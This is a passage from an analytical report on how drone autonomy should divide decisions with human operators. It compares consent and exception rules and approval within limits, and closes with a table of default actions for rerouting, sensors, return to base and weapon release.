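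The break-even condition gives limited support for such a change, because it doesn't depend on how many requests go unanswered. If consent is the better rule for a weapon, a busy operator is a reason to reduce the number of requests or add staff, not to let the weapon fire without consent.

For route changes, switching between the two rules can make sense if consent has some other benefit. Suppose that asking for approval keeps the operator better informed, and that this is worth 10 points per 100 requests. With the point values used earlier for route changes, consent loses 1.7 points more than exception when 2 of the 100 requests go unanswered, so consent is still better overall. When 20 go unanswered, it loses 17 points more, and exception is better. This fits the surveyed airline pilots' shift towards exception under high workload.

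The switch still creates a risk of mode errors. Letting the operator make the switch, or at least agree beforehand to its conditions, would reduce that risk. An automatic switch also requires a reliable measure of workload, and utilisation is a poor measure when operators overlook requests.

### Approval in advance within limits

Advance approval avoids some of these problems because the rule doesn't have to change in flight. Before take-off, an operator could approve any detour that adds less than two minutes, stays outside no-fly zones and keeps the planned arrival slot. The drone would take those detours without asking and request approval for any others. In the earlier example, five drones keep an operator busy 64% of the time. That would drop to 13% if four in five requests fell within the approved limits.

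The limits need to cover effects on other tasks, such as a missed strike slot, as well as the route itself. Ten approved detours of under two minutes each could together use up the fuel for the return flight, so the software needs a cumulative limit as well as one for each detour.

Approval also becomes outdated. An approved flight path over empty sea may remain safe for an hour, while an approved target in a town may become unacceptable within seconds. Approval should therefore expire sooner when the situation can change faster. Directive 3000.09's limits on time and area serve this purpose for weapons, but they don't detect changes within those limits.

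### Automatic arming with approved firing

A task can also be split so that the machine prepares an action and the operator approves the final step. If the drone in the MIT simulation had armed itself, the operator could have spent all 30 seconds of the arming and firing windows checking the target. Firing, unlike arming, can't be reversed, so the operator would be approving the step where an error would do permanent harm.

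Automating preparation also removes one chance to notice a problem. With automatic arming, an operator could bomb a cancelled target with one click instead of two. That may be acceptable if the operator uses the time saved for checking. But preparation must not be able to trigger the shot, as it did in the F/A-18 shootdown.

The rule can instead depend on whether the command is to fire or to stop, so that firing needs the operator's approval but a cancellation from commanders stops the weapon automatically. An enemy or a software fault could then send a false cancellation and block a necessary shot. In a planned strike, blocking a shot by mistake is usually less serious than firing by mistake. That might not be true in missile defence, so the same arrangement would need a human check or stronger protection against false orders.

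### Six kinds of decision

The table applies these arguments to six kinds of decision, with separate rows for planned strikes and missile defence. E marks an entry based on evidence (a measurement, an incident or a written rule), and J marks a judgement. Every default action is a judgement, because none of the simulator experiments changed only what happened when the operator failed to answer.

For sensors, the suggested default depends on what the camera is doing. Turning it away from a convoy could lose the convoy for good, while turning an idle camera does almost no harm. Return to base needs a default even if the designer prefers management by consent, because the drone has to do something when the link fails. European product rules therefore require several classes of small drone to have a predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less danger to others.

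| Decision | Time available | Reversibility | Cost of a wrongful action | Cost of a missed action | Usual rule | Sensible default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | About 5 s to respond to a resolution advisory (E) | Usually reversible (J) | A short deviation, or danger from terrain or other traffic (E) | A collision (E) | Immediate compliance by the pilot; automatic on some aircraft (E) | Manoeuvre, with an override (J) |
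| Rerouting | Often tens of seconds (J) | Usually reversible, at a cost in time and fuel (J) | Delay or a missed arrival slot (J) | Loss of the drone (J) | Varies from consent to fully automatic (E) | Detour within approved limits; otherwise circle short of the threat (J) |
| Task reassignment | Seconds to minutes (J) | Reversible until the drone is too far away or has acted (J) | Another task goes undone (J) | The original task goes undone (J) | Varies from approval of each plan to automatic allocation (E) | Reassign unarmed tasks within the approved plan (J) |
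| Sensor use | Seconds to minutes (J) | The camera can turn back, but the missed view is lost (J) | Losing sight of the current subject (J) | Missing a new event (J) | No single usual rule (J) | Stay on an active subject; turn an idle camera (J) |
| Return to base | Minutes when fuel is low; no time to ask once the link fails (J) | Reversible while fuel lasts (J) | An abandoned mission (J) | A crash or a lost drone (J) | Pre-programmed response to a lost link (E) | Return or land by a route checked before take-off (J) |
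| Weapon release: planned strike | 20 s in the MIT simulation (E); often longer (J) | Irreversible for a bomb; some missiles can abort (E) | Deaths of civilians or friendly forces (E) | The target escapes (J) | An operator selects the target, but software may time the shot (E) | Do not release (J) |
| Weapon release: missile defence | Seconds to about a minute (E) | Abort possible for some missiles, but only briefly (E) | Friendly or civilian aircraft shot down (E) | A hit on a ship, base or city (J) | Approval in most modes; supervised automatic fire in heavy attacks (E) | Hold fire unless a commander has activated automatic defence for that threat (J) |
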